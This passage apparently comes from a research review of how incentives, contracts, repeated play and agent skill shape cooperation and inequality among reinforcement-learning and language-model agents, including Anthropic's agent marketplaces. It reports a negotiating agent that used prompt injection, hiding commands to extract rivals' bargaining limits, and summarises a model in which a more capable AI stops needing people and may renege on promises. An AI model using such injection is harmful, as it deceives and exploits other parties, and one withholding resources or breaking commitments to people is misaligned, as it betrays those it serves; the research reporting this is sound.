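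Training agents to maximise their total reward does not guarantee them equal rewards either. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, trained four agents this way in a version of Clean Up. The agents earned the highest total of all the designs tested, but only two received any reward.

The same researchers also built agents that give away part of their reward. Each agent compares how well off it is after another agent's action with what it would expect from that agent's predicted behaviour, and gives more when the improvement is larger. In a Clean Up run examined in detail, one agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing directly, but received the most in gifts. The Gini coefficient was about 0.20 after gifts, compared with 0.50 for the agents trained on total reward. When one gift-giver played with three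 selfish learners, its gifts led one of them to clean. In the same position, an agent trained on total reward did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing.

In an older design, agents learned what payments to make. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after further learning, often in later games, so ordinary reinforcement learning rarely connects the payment with its benefit. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced agents that worked out how a payment would change the recipient's next learning step and how that change would affect their own reward. In one test, an escape game, an agent earned 10 by leaving through a door, but only if another agent gave up 1 to pull a lever. Pairs came close to the maximum total of 9.

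Yang and colleagues' agents treated payments as a cost when learning what to offer, but Kong and colleagues point out that the payments were not deducted from the payer's reward, so the scheme added reward to the game. Recipients could not refuse payments. When only one agent in a prisoner's dilemma could pay, that agent got the other to cooperate but kept defecting itself.

There is less evidence here for two other designs. Schmid and colleagues proposed a marketplace where agents trade stakes in one another's future rewards, which gives each buyer a reason to help the seller. Willis and colleagues object that the agents must first work out a fair price. Hughes and colleagues (2018) gave agents an internal penalty for unequal outcomes, so an agent that falls behind has a reason to punish selfish agents, even when doing so lowers its own reward. In Kong and colleagues' version of Clean Up,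 inequality-averse agents earned less than gift-givers, but the researchers had removed the beam that agents could use against each other, so this did not test the design at its best.

### Contracts between language-model agents

In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, payment contracts produced more cooperation than the other mechanisms. These contracts took effect only if every player signed. A right to refuse lets an agent avoid a contract that would leave it worse off, but the other side may still take most of the gain.

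*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts between agents with unequal alternatives to cooperating. Two agents, Red and Blue, had to cross a small board and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square. Red started with red chips and Blue with blue ones. An agent that reached the goal scored 20 points plus 5 for each chip it had left, while one that did not scored nothing. On 40 of the 80 boards, Red could cross alone but Blue needed Red's help. Each of six models played against a copy of itself.

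Both agents could gain from a deal. For example, Red might score 70 alone and Blue 0, but Red can score 75 and Blue 65 if Red pays for one of Blue's steps and Blue pays for two of Red's. Yet without contracts, no model left both agents better off on these boards than if they had played alone. The agents could promise to pay for each other's steps, but they failed to keep 32% of these promises on average across all boards, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

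A contract named the squares each agent would give chips for, and a program transferred the chips automatically. With this contract, Blue's average reward on the unequal boards rose by 68%, while Red's did not change significantly. In 49% of cases on these boards, the contract covered the same number of squares for each side, so Red made little use of its stronger position.

The terms were much less equal when agents negotiated over points from their finishing scores. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one agent was to receive points from the other, and for the Qwen models this figure was 74%. When Red made a take-it-or-leave-it demand, it secured a net 7.4 points on average. Points may be easier to bargain over than squares because an agent can value an offer without working out a new route.

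An incomplete contract can also be worse than none. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract and 79% of the time with a contract that a program carried out. When a judge model instead interpreted the agents' negotiation in ordinary language, both reached the goal 46% of the time. Both types of contract covered only about 1.3 squares per agent, so the agents still had to trade for the rest. Agents with ordinary-language contracts traded less, and when they declined a trade, they nearly always cited the contract as the reason.

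Binding payments can also serve the payer at others' expense. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) cites a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that when every player can offer payments before a game, the offers that would support the best joint outcome are not always in each player's interest.

### Credit for what each agent contributed

In the escape game, any payment above 1 makes pulling the lever worthwhile, so the agent at the door can keep almost all of the gain. Under the Shapley value, the two agents split the net gain of 9 equally because neither can earn anything alone. The agent at the door therefore owes the agent at the lever 5.5, which covers the 1 lost by pulling it plus a 4.5 share of the net gain.

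Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Coop*, tested this approach with self-interested agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Agents using ordinary negotiation solved the game only sometimes. When asked to consider whether their actions helped or harmed others, they cooperated, but often on uneven terms that favoured the first to secure an agreement. When they also estimated contributions and renegotiated after the task, the shares came close to the Shapley values.

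The formula for this last step is wrong because it counts only what an agent adds to the full team and ignores smaller teams. In the escape game, it would credit each agent with all 9 units, so the credits would add up to twice the total available. The agents still negotiated a sensible split, so the result may come more from their own reasoning than from the formula.

In a harder test, four agents fought a monster together. Attacking earned an agent 2 points directly, while protecting or healing teammates earned only 0.5. Agents that only negotiated attacked too much and neglected protection. When they also received credit for their contributions, they shared the protective work and performed better.

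A third test, in a simulated software company, provides less evidence about incentives. It compared each role's share of the reward with its share of the code, decisions, documents and fixes. On one task, the programmer contributed between 31% and 47% but received 25% of the reward, the same as the chief technology officer, who contributed at most 12%. Hua and colleagues say humans assigned these rewards, so the comparison does not show that the agents would have agreed on a fair division.

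*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes using Shapley shares to train teams of language models, with negative credit for agents that make the result worse. Calculating the shares exactly requires knowing what every possible team would have achieved. Six agents can form 63 teams, almost none of which did the task.

### Rewards for agents that work in sequence

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, developed a reward scheme for language models that improve an answer one after another. If C is the quality of the final answer, B is the target, and n is the number of agents, each agent's reward is

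−(own cost) + (ρ/n) × C + γ × (own score/B) × C,

minus a penalty P if C falls short of B. The second term is an equal share of the group's result. The third is a bonus that grows with both the agent's own score and the final result, so an agent that coasts on others' work loses part of it. The designer creates these rewards as a training signal, and an evaluator has to score each agent's output.

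Liang and colleagues prove that for suitable values of ρ, γ and P, there is only one equilibrium, in which every agent contributes and the team succeeds. This result depends partly on the assumptions, including that a model always contributes at least a little and that ρ/n exceeds the cost of improving an answer even at the highest quality. The second assumption makes effort worthwhile for the last agent, whose answer is the final one, even without the bonus.

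The table shows accuracy without and with the scheme on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The mixed team consisted of Llama 3.1 8B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Qwen3 8B.

| Team | Answers each model saw | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Previous one | 72% → 78% | 79% → 93% |
| Mixed | All earlier ones | 71% → 72% | 77% → 96% |
| Three copies of Qwen3 | Previous one | 71% → 78% | 77% → 94% |
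| Three copies of Qwen3 | All earlier ones | 68% → 80% | 74% → 95% |

On mathematics, a single Qwen3 model scored 89% to 92%, depending on the prompt. Much of the improvement therefore recovered accuracy the models had lost by working in a chain. The comparison also lacks a version trained the same way but with a plain team reward, so it does not show how much the bonus contributed.

The models' ability also limited the effect of incentives. When the smallest model gave the final answer, accuracy was 44% to 56% on knowledge questions and 61% to 72% on mathematics. When either larger model gave it, accuracy was at least 69% on knowledge questions and at least 90% on mathematics.

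### When help is invisible

Gifts and bonuses both depend on someone noticing a contribution. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied a task in which neither agent could notice the other's contribution. Two agents shared one key. Each earned a reward for opening its own door, and both earned a larger one if they opened both doors. The first agent therefore had to drop the key after using it, and it lost nothing by doing so. But an agent that found the key could not tell whether the other had left it there.

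With every learning algorithm the researchers tried, agents earned the larger reward less often than agents acting at random. Several of the algorithms were designed to work out each agent's contribution to a shared reward, and agents trained with some of these almost stopped dropping the key. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

Showing each agent its own last action did help. Combined with the agent's memory, this made it possible to connect dropping the key with the later reward. Even then, only the simplest policy-gradient agents learned to cooperate, and their success varied widely until the researchers added a correction to the learning rule. A shared reward can therefore give agents an incentive to cooperate without being enough for them to learn how.

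### Who gains when the total rises

When all agents share the same fraction of their rewards, the gaps in a given set of rewards always narrow. Sharing multiplies the difference between any two agents' rewards by (ns − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of agents and s is the fraction each agent keeps. With seven agents and s = 0.25, differences shrink to an eighth of their original size, and with a full team reward they disappear.

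Gifts reduce inequality when the agents doing useful work earn little, as in Clean Up. They do nothing for an agent that cannot help, because agents give only in return for actions that benefited them. Contribution credit has the same limitation, which is why poorer players fell behind under Koster and colleagues' proportional rule. Liang and colleagues' bonus also gives a more capable agent a larger reward for the same final answer, though their system uses this reward only to guide training. Agents that are averse to inequality can reduce it just by punishing the richest, which makes nobody better off.

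Incentive payments are designed to change behaviour, so they need only cover what the recipient loses by changing it. They can raise the total reward while leaving nearly all the gain with the payer, as in the escape game.

A poor agent may be unable to make even a small payment. Suppose help would be worth 6 to an agent and cost its partner 1, but the agent has only 0.5 to spend. If the partner insists on payment in advance, they miss a combined gain of 5. A designer could fund the payment, or the agent could pay later from the 6 if a contract binds it to do so and the partner accepts the risk that the help fails.

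In Wyse and colleagues' contracts, agents promised to hand over chips or points later. An agent that could not supply a promised chip scored zero for the whole game. Points contracts avoided this risk because an agent owed points only if it reached the goal, but they also produced the most one-sided terms.

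## When repeated dealing protects the weaker agent and when it locks in a loss

Agents that expect to meet again can enforce an agreement without a contract, because each can later punish the other for breaking it. The threat of punishment can sustain cooperation, but it can also keep a weaker agent in an unfair deal.

### How one threat supports both cooperation and tribute

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1 over and over. Both cooperate, but if either breaks the agreement, both defect from then on. Each agent gives every round 0.9 times the weight of the one before, so the current round makes up a tenth of the total and all later rounds make up nine tenths. An agent that defects gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth

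0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3

per round on average. Cooperating is worth 3, so neither agent has a reason to defect.

Now suppose the stronger agent also demands a tribute of t in every round. The weaker agent gets 3 − t per round if it cooperates and pays. If it defects and keeps its money, the agreement ends and it gets the equivalent of 1.3 per round. It complies as long as 3 − t is at least 1.3, so the stronger agent can take up to 1.7. At that maximum, the stronger agent gets 4.7 per round and the weaker agent gets 1.3. The pair still earns 6 per round, the highest possible total, but its Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.28.

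The threat is credible because defecting is each agent's best choice when it expects the other to defect. But the same threat would also support an even split, or a tribute from the stronger agent to the weaker one. Repetition makes all these deals stable, so bargaining power or convention determines which one the agents reach.

Patience makes the weaker agent easier to exploit here, because an agent that values the future of the relationship more will give up more to keep it. If the weaker agent gives the next round a weight of w, the largest tribute it will give is 3w − 1, which is 0.5 when w is 0.5 and 1.97 when w is 0.99. Patience helps an agent, however, when the two take turns making offers.

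People also pay tributes, sometimes when the theoretical prediction is that they will refuse. *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* describes an earlier experiment in which one person in each pair demanded cash every round and could punish a refusal. In theory, nobody would punish or pay, but those who made the demands punished more often and more severely as they gained experience, and most of the others paid.

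### Leaving, with and without a record

The weaker agent's position improves if it can find another partner. Suppose a new relationship is worth 2.5 per round. An agent that defects and then leaves gets 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.65, so the tribute can be at most 0.35. If the new relationship is worth 3, defecting and leaving is worth 3.1. This is more than the 3 an agent gets by cooperating without a tribute, so cooperation fails.

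A record of conduct can solve this problem. Suppose new partners defect against any agent that has cheated before, but welcome one that left its last partner without cheating. Cheating is again worth only 1.3, while an honest agent can still leave for a better deal.

| Value of a new relationship | Largest tribute without a record | Largest tribute with a record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
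| 3 | Cooperation fails | 0 |

Being able to leave therefore protects the weaker agent, but without a record it also protects agents that cheat. In the middle row, the record slightly raises the tribute because the weaker agent can no longer threaten to cheat as it leaves.

A hazing period can deter cheating when there are no records, but it also makes leaving less attractive to honest agents. One round of mutual defection lowers the value of a new relationship to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8. This is just enough to stop cheating and allows a tribute of only 0.08. Three rounds lower the value to 2.46 and allow a tribute of 0.39.

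These figures assume that the next partner demands no tribute. If every partner demands the same tribute, a single hazing round allows it to be as high as 0.42. An agent may also have poor alternatives because the most productive agents prefer to work with each other, and a strong partner can then take more from that agent.

Even without records, the option to leave raised average cooperation in *repeated games with partner choice* by 42% across the settings tested. While defectors are rare, an agent does well to stay with a defector and defect in return, because this keeps the defector from exploiting anyone else. Leaving works better when defectors are common, because they then mostly meet each other.

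How long relationships last also matters. *Defectors' intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game* cites Křivan and Cressman's proof that when agents follow Out-for-Tat, cooperators and defectors can coexist stably if two cooperators expect to play more than ((b + c)/(b − c))² rounds together. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is four rounds.

### Extortion without an explicit demand

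An agent can also take a larger share without asking for a payment, as Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. The agent cooperates somewhat less often than its partner, in a pattern that still rewards the partner for cooperating. This extortion strategy needs to remember only the last round. The table gives an example based on their formulas and the payoffs used here.

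| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 50% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 30% |
| Both defected | 0% |

Suppose the partner always cooperates, and let f be the share of rounds in which the extortioner does. Then f = 0.8f + 0.3(1 − f), so f = 0.6. The extortioner averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4 per round, and the partner averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

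Compared with mutual defection, where each gets 1, the extortioner gains 2.4 and the partner gains 0.8. Press and Dyson prove that this three-to-one ratio holds in the long run whatever the partner does, even if the partner has a longer memory. The partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much, and it does best by always cooperating. The pair then earns 5.2 in total, less than the 6 it would earn under a tribute, because the extortioner sometimes defects.

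An extortioner can choose a higher ratio, but with these payoffs it can never average more than 3.67. As the ratio rises, the partner's best payoff falls towards 1, so the partner has little reason to cooperate. A ratio of 1 is fair, and tit-for-tat is one strategy that produces it.

The partner's response depends on whether it thinks the extortioner might change. In Press and Dyson's numerical tests, partners that adjusted their behaviour to raise their own payoffs always ended up giving the extortioner its maximum payoff. A partner that expects the extortioner to react faces something like an ultimatum game. It can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both agents' payoffs, in the hope of better terms. Refusing gains the partner nothing if the extortioner's strategy is fixed.

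### Why extortion often fails to spread

Extortion works against cooperators but not against other extortioners. Two such extortioners eventually defect in the same round, and then neither cooperates again. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that extortionate strategies evolve into less coercive ones unless they can recognise each other. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that generous strategies, which forgive defection, came to dominate all but the smallest evolving populations.

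These results are less reassuring when the two sides come from different populations, such as employers and workers. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) found that extortion is much more likely to succeed in this case. Extortioners from one population never play each other, so the success of extortion does not undermine it.

People often resist extortion even when doing so earns them less. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 people each play 60 rounds against a program, without telling them what they were playing against. People cooperated 34% of the time with extortionate programs and 68% with generous ones, although the financial incentive to cooperate was similar. The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners but made only 19 to 21 cents per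 round, while the generous ones made about 24 cents.

When a person reduced their cooperation with a strong extortioner by ten percentage points, they lost about 1.1 cents per round and the program lost 2.9 cents. This punishment could not change the program's fixed strategy, but it might have changed a person's. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) found the opposite in a long-run experiment, where extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. People may need many rounds to learn that resisting does not help.

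Language-model agents can give in too easily or resist too much. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models against extortionate and generous programs for 30 rounds. The two ordinary instruction-tuned models cooperated about equally with both, and one of them, Llama 3.1, cooperated more after a partner exploited it than after mutual cooperation. The three reasoning models mostly ended close to mutual defection with extortioners. In one recorded example, Qwen3 defected because it had worked out the best move for a single round.

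When Qwen3 was reminded that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score, the gap between its cooperation with generous and extortionate programs grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. It cooperated steadily with the generous programs, but its cooperation with the extortionate ones still collapsed. Since the extortionate programs never changed their strategies, giving in to them would have earned Qwen3 a higher total score. The reminder therefore made the model more like the people who resisted extortion than like an agent that maximises its long-run payoff.

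### When only one side can replace its partner

Partner choice protects a weaker agent only if that agent can choose its partners. Suppose instead the stronger agent can replace the weaker one, which then sits idle and earns nothing. Defecting is then worth only 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 to the weaker agent, so the tribute can rise from 1.7 to 2.6.

In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) tested this kind of power with 167 students. In each group, one central player played a prisoner's dilemma with two partners at once for 60 rounds. In some groups, a third person waited without pay, and every ten rounds the central player could replace one of the active partners with this person.

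When central players could not replace their partners, one of 17 behaved like an extortioner, meaning that the player cooperated clearly less than their partners but still gave those partners a reason to cooperate. With replacement, 13 of 29 did. These extortioners earned 27.1 cents per game and their partners earned 16.1. In the other groups with replacement, both sides earned 22.1. Central players replaced a partner in 51% of cases when the partner had cooperated half the time or less, and in 17% of cases when the partner had cooperated more.

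Replacement increased cooperation over time, as models of partner selection predict, and hardly changed the average partner's pay per game (19.4 cents, compared with 18.8 without replacement). But one of the three partners was always idle, so the average partner earned only about 12.9 cents per round. The threat of exclusion mainly worsened the terms for partners of extortioners, while having one partner sit out reduced participation in every group with replacement.

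### Avoiding the bullies

If every agent can choose whom to approach, weak agents may be able to isolate strong ones. In *Avoiding the Bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) simulated this with groups of reinforcement learners, usually 20 per group, that differed in fighting ability. In each round, every agent visited one other agent, and both chose to be aggressive or to yield. If only one was aggressive, it got 1 and the other got 0.4. If both yielded, each got 0.6. If both were aggressive, the stronger agent got f and the weaker one got nothing.

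Agents can avoid fights by following a convention, such as visitors being aggressive and hosts yielding. But once f reaches 0.4, the strongest agent does at least as well by fighting as by yielding, so it can be aggressive whether it is visiting or hosting. Foley and colleagues call such agents bullies. The table shows what happened with f = 0.6.

| Matching and power | Who earned most | Share of encounters that were fights | Long-run inequality |
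|---|---|---|---|
| Random matching, fixed ranks | Strong agents | 31% | Highest |
| Partner choice, fixed ranks | Weak agents | Very few | Lower |
| Partner choice, ranks based on past earnings | No agent for long | 11% | None |

Under random matching, bullies became more common as f rose, and the convention broke down at around f = 0.7. After that, the stronger half was always aggressive and the weaker half always yielded. With partner choice, agents learned not to visit bullies, so the convention survived however large f was, even when agents changed partners very slowly.

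Partner choice made weak agents richer than strong ones because weak agents attracted more visitors. A bully that visits a yielding host and receives no visitors gets 1 in total. A weak agent that also gets 1 from its own visit, and gains 0.4 from yielding to each of three visitors, gets 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2. Hosts could not refuse visitors, so if yielding meant a loss instead of a gain, every aggressive visitor would make a popular host poorer.

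When ranks depended on past earnings, the agents took turns at the top. An agent with many visitors became rich and rose in rank, then became aggressive as a host. Others stopped visiting it, its earnings and rank fell, and it went back to yielding. All agents spent about the same time at each rank, so inequality disappeared in the long run, although the agents were still unequal at any given moment. When agents changed partners slowly, a cycle could last longer than the entire million-round simulation. Foley and colleagues suggest that this may be why the rich often keep getting richer even where people can change partners.

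### Losses that carry over

The cycle in these simulations works because a poor agent can always visit someone and recover. In practice, a bad deal may leave an agent without the resources to find a better one. Suppose an agent needs 1 per round to keep running and must spend 5 to search for a new partner. If it earns 3 per round, it can save enough in three rounds, but it needs 17 rounds if it gives up the maximum tribute of 1.7 each time.

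Kejriwal and Luo (2025), in *Modeling Inequality in Complex Networks of Strategic Agents using Iterative Game-Theoretic Transactions*, simulated a more extreme case, in which agents that ran out of money could never play again. Thousands of agents on three real networks each started with 100 units. When both partners cooperated, each received 1 unit from a central bank, and when both defected, each paid the bank 2. If only one defected, it took 3 from the other. Thus 34 encounters with defectors could eliminate a cooperator that had gained nothing in the meantime.

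In most simulations, inequality rose sharply at first, then fell or levelled off. It kept growing mainly when cooperators or tit-for-tat agents had replaced some of the defectors and the bank had unlimited money. The bank could then reward cooperating pairs indefinitely, while agents that had already lost everything received nothing.

The simulations show how a lack of money can end an agent's chances of taking part, but not how earnings improve its bargaining position. Rich and poor agents faced the same payoffs, nobody bargained, and no agent changed its strategy or its place in the network. Where earnings do not carry over, a disadvantage may last without growing, as it did for the players labelled AI.

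### When the stronger side no longer needs the weaker one

Under tribute and extortion, the stronger agent still has a reason to keep the weaker one cooperating. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines what happens as that reason disappears. It models humanity and AI as two parties that divide resources by bargaining.

A party's disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails, can differ from its no-interaction baseline, which is what it would have if the two parties had never met. Suppose people had 10 before AI but would keep only 6 if bargaining failed, because AI systems would outbid them for land and energy. They would accept a deal worth 7, although it leaves them 3 worse off than before AI. Leaving the negotiation would not help, because they can no longer get back to 10.

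In the model, an AI that has all the resources but no human help produces a fraction θ of what it could produce with that help. If people receive a share x of the resources and cooperate, the AI produces a fraction 1 − x of that maximum. An AI that does not care about people will therefore give them at most 1 − θ of the resources. If it depends on them for 40% of its output (θ = 0.6), the limit is 40%.

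People may not need that much. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need only a quarter of those resources to be as well off as before. Exchange can then benefit both sides if θ is below 0.75 and a quarter is also enough to sustain the labour and institutions the AI relies on. The AI's overall capability does not affect this limit, because it increases output with and without human help in the same proportion.

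An AI with strong bargaining power may give people less than they had before, even while it needs them. Competition between AI systems for human partners raises the human share, but never above 1 − θ. If several identical groups separately offer the same input that an AI needs, they bid the price down until each gets only its disagreement payoff.

People also have power if they can impose costs on the AI when bargaining fails. With θ = 1, an uncaring AI would leave them as well off as before only if those costs, as a fraction of what the AI could produce, exceeded the share of resources they need. A fixed cost therefore matters less as the AI's output grows.

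Without either kind of power, people depend on the AI caring about their welfare. Mohseni models the AI's payoff as a weighted average of its own goal and the human payoff. In the example where people need a quarter of the resources, the weight on the human payoff must be at least 0.28 if the AI's capability is 1, 0.80 if it is 10 and 0.98 if it is 100. These numbers depend on the units, but the required weight approaches 1 if the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing relative to people's. If human productivity grows as fast as AI capability, the weight can stay well below 1.

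Repeated bargaining between people and an AI creates a further problem when the AI is becoming stronger. The AI may promise good terms for later, but it will have less reason to keep the promise once it is more independent. People might therefore stop its development while they still can, even when continuing could have benefited both sides. A binding commitment would prevent this loss, and people are in the best position to secure one while the AI still needs them.

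The model assumes without proof that as AI becomes more capable, it will need people less, have more bargaining power and be harder for people to harm, and that a breakdown in bargaining will hurt people more. Mohseni accepts that AI could remain dependent on people if there are new tasks for them to do. The prediction that people end up worse off than before AI also requires that they lose something they already have when bargaining fails. If an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything people have, the two sides might stop benefiting each other, but people would keep what they had before.

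## When people are represented by agents of unequal ability

People may bargain through AI agents. Two people selling identical bicycles to the same potential buyers can then get different prices because one has a better agent. The Nash bargaining solution leaves out this source of bargaining power because it assumes both negotiators are equally skilled.

### How an agent's skill helps its user

Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $80. A skilled agent for the seller might find a second buyer, which improves the seller's outside option. It might also open with a higher asking price, concede less at each step, or work out from the buyer's messages that $80 is the limit. But if it holds out for $85, the sale falls through and both sides lose.

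An agent's skill can affect both how often the person it represents gets a deal and how good the terms are. An agent that closes 80% of its negotiations and gets half the surplus each time earns 40% of the available surplus. One that closes only 50% but gets 70% of the surplus each time earns 35%.

### Opus and Haiku in the same market

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting their users.

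Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned about the different models only at the end. They exchanged goods according to the results of one all-Opus market, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

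The table compares Opus with Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per user | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
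| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The price differences are large relative to the median price of $12 and the mean of about $20. The average participant made about 2.8 sales and 2.8 purchases per market, so using Opus instead of Haiku for those deals would be worth about $14.50.

Two items illustrate how the more capable agents got higher prices as sellers. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. In an all-Opus market, the seller's agent asked around $75 for the bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference.

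Deals between an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 in the table, probably because the two averages cover different items, while the table compares prices for the same item. The table's figures include only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect on price if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, though that skill would also benefit the user.

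The 2.07 extra deals are a large increase, since the average participant made about 5.7 deals per market. Most of the extra deals were probably purchases. Participants listed about eight items each, so the 6.6-point difference in the chance of selling, even if real, would add only about 0.55 sales per participant. Extra purchases help users only if they want the items, and one Opus agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

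People with the weaker model did not seem to notice a disadvantage. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance, but the survey could also have missed a moderate preference for Opus. Some participants may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

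The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the models, and they traded with colleagues. The company also did little to make the market competitive. Commercial agents with stronger incentives might produce a larger gap, or users with more at stake might supervise their agents more closely.

### Better models and better instructions

Users can also tell their agents how to negotiate, but this made little difference in Project Deal. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, mainly because they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for asking prices, Anthropic found an effect of about $1, which was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less. However, participants chose their own instructions, so these results are less reliable than the comparison of randomly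 assigned models.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude about their reading tastes for about five minutes. Their agents then traded the books. Anthropic reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

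According to the French technology site Clubic, 201 employees took part. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, while the other half also had to help make sure everyone left with a book. These cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Yet the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher than the cooperative ones, while agents running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those running on Haiku, so the model made about six times as much difference as the instructions.

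These scores depend on Claude's ranking of the books for each person, which was often wrong. Participants ranked ten books themselves, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. A better negotiator gets more of the books it ranks highly, so some of Opus's advantage may have gone toward books the user did not prefer. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the participants. A longer interview might therefore help some users more than a better negotiator would.

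Instructions made a clear difference in a competition at MIT, where 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran all the agents on the same small model, GPT-4o mini, and paired every agent with every other. The paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, and Clubic reports a later total of more than 180,000. The agents negotiated over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on points that mattered less to them.

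Agents whose prompts emphasised warmth reached more deals but got a smaller share when they did. In the lease and job negotiations, they still earned more overall because fewer of their talks failed. Agents with dominant prompts got better terms in the deals they made, but those deals created less joint value. These are correlations between outcomes and the warmth and dominance scores that another model, GPT-4.5, gave the prompts, so the prompts may have differed in other ways too.

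The best prompt overall told its agent to prepare by working out its priorities, its price limits, the other side's likely aims and a strategy. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and the 93rd for the value it claimed for itself, and other agents rated it among the best to deal with.

An agent with a different prompt claimed the most value by using prompt injection, which meant hiding commands in its messages that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions. The agents that dealt with it gave it ratings in the bottom 4% of the competition. Those ratings could not hurt its later negotiations because the agents had no memory of earlier encounters. If they could have chosen partners by rating, it might have closed far fewer deals.

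The results may differ from Anthropic's because the competitors put more effort into their prompts. They had five days to test and refine their final versions, while participants in Project Deal mostly described a negotiating style in a short interview. Most users are unlikely to spend days on a prompt, so they will depend more on the model and any instructions from its provider.

Yale researchers also compared five leading models in 15,000 simulated negotiations, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The announcement did not name the models or the winner.

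### When more information reduces the total

The prompt injection worked because knowing the other side's limits is valuable. A marketplace could instead give this information to everyone, but that can reduce the total gain. Suppose agent A has two units of good X and agent B has two units of good Y. A values each X at 1 and each Y at 3, while B values each X at 3 and each Y at 1.

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total gain |
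|---|---|---|---|
| One X for one Y | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two X for two Y | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| One X for two Y | 5 | 1 | 6 |

To find the best trade, A only needs to know that B prefers X. If A also knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain by giving two Y for one X. This deal raises A's gain from 4 to 5 but lowers B's from 4 to 1.

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) recorded the same sequence of trades between two agents running on Claude Sonnet 5. The agents traded one for one when each knew only its own values, two for two when each also knew the other's ranking of the goods, and one for two when each knew the other's exact values. The researchers tested ten models in such trades, price bargaining and auctions. In the main experiments, each model played against copies of itself, and every agent had instructions to maximise its own gain.

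In the trading game, GPT-6 Sol achieved 98% of the maximum total gain with rankings and 91% with exact values. In markets where agent B had the better opportunity to take more for itself, exact values raised B's gain by 11 percentage points of the maximum total and lowered A's by 22.5. But exact values helped Sonnet 5's agents find better trades. Despite the example above, this raised their average total gain from 72% to 86% of the maximum.

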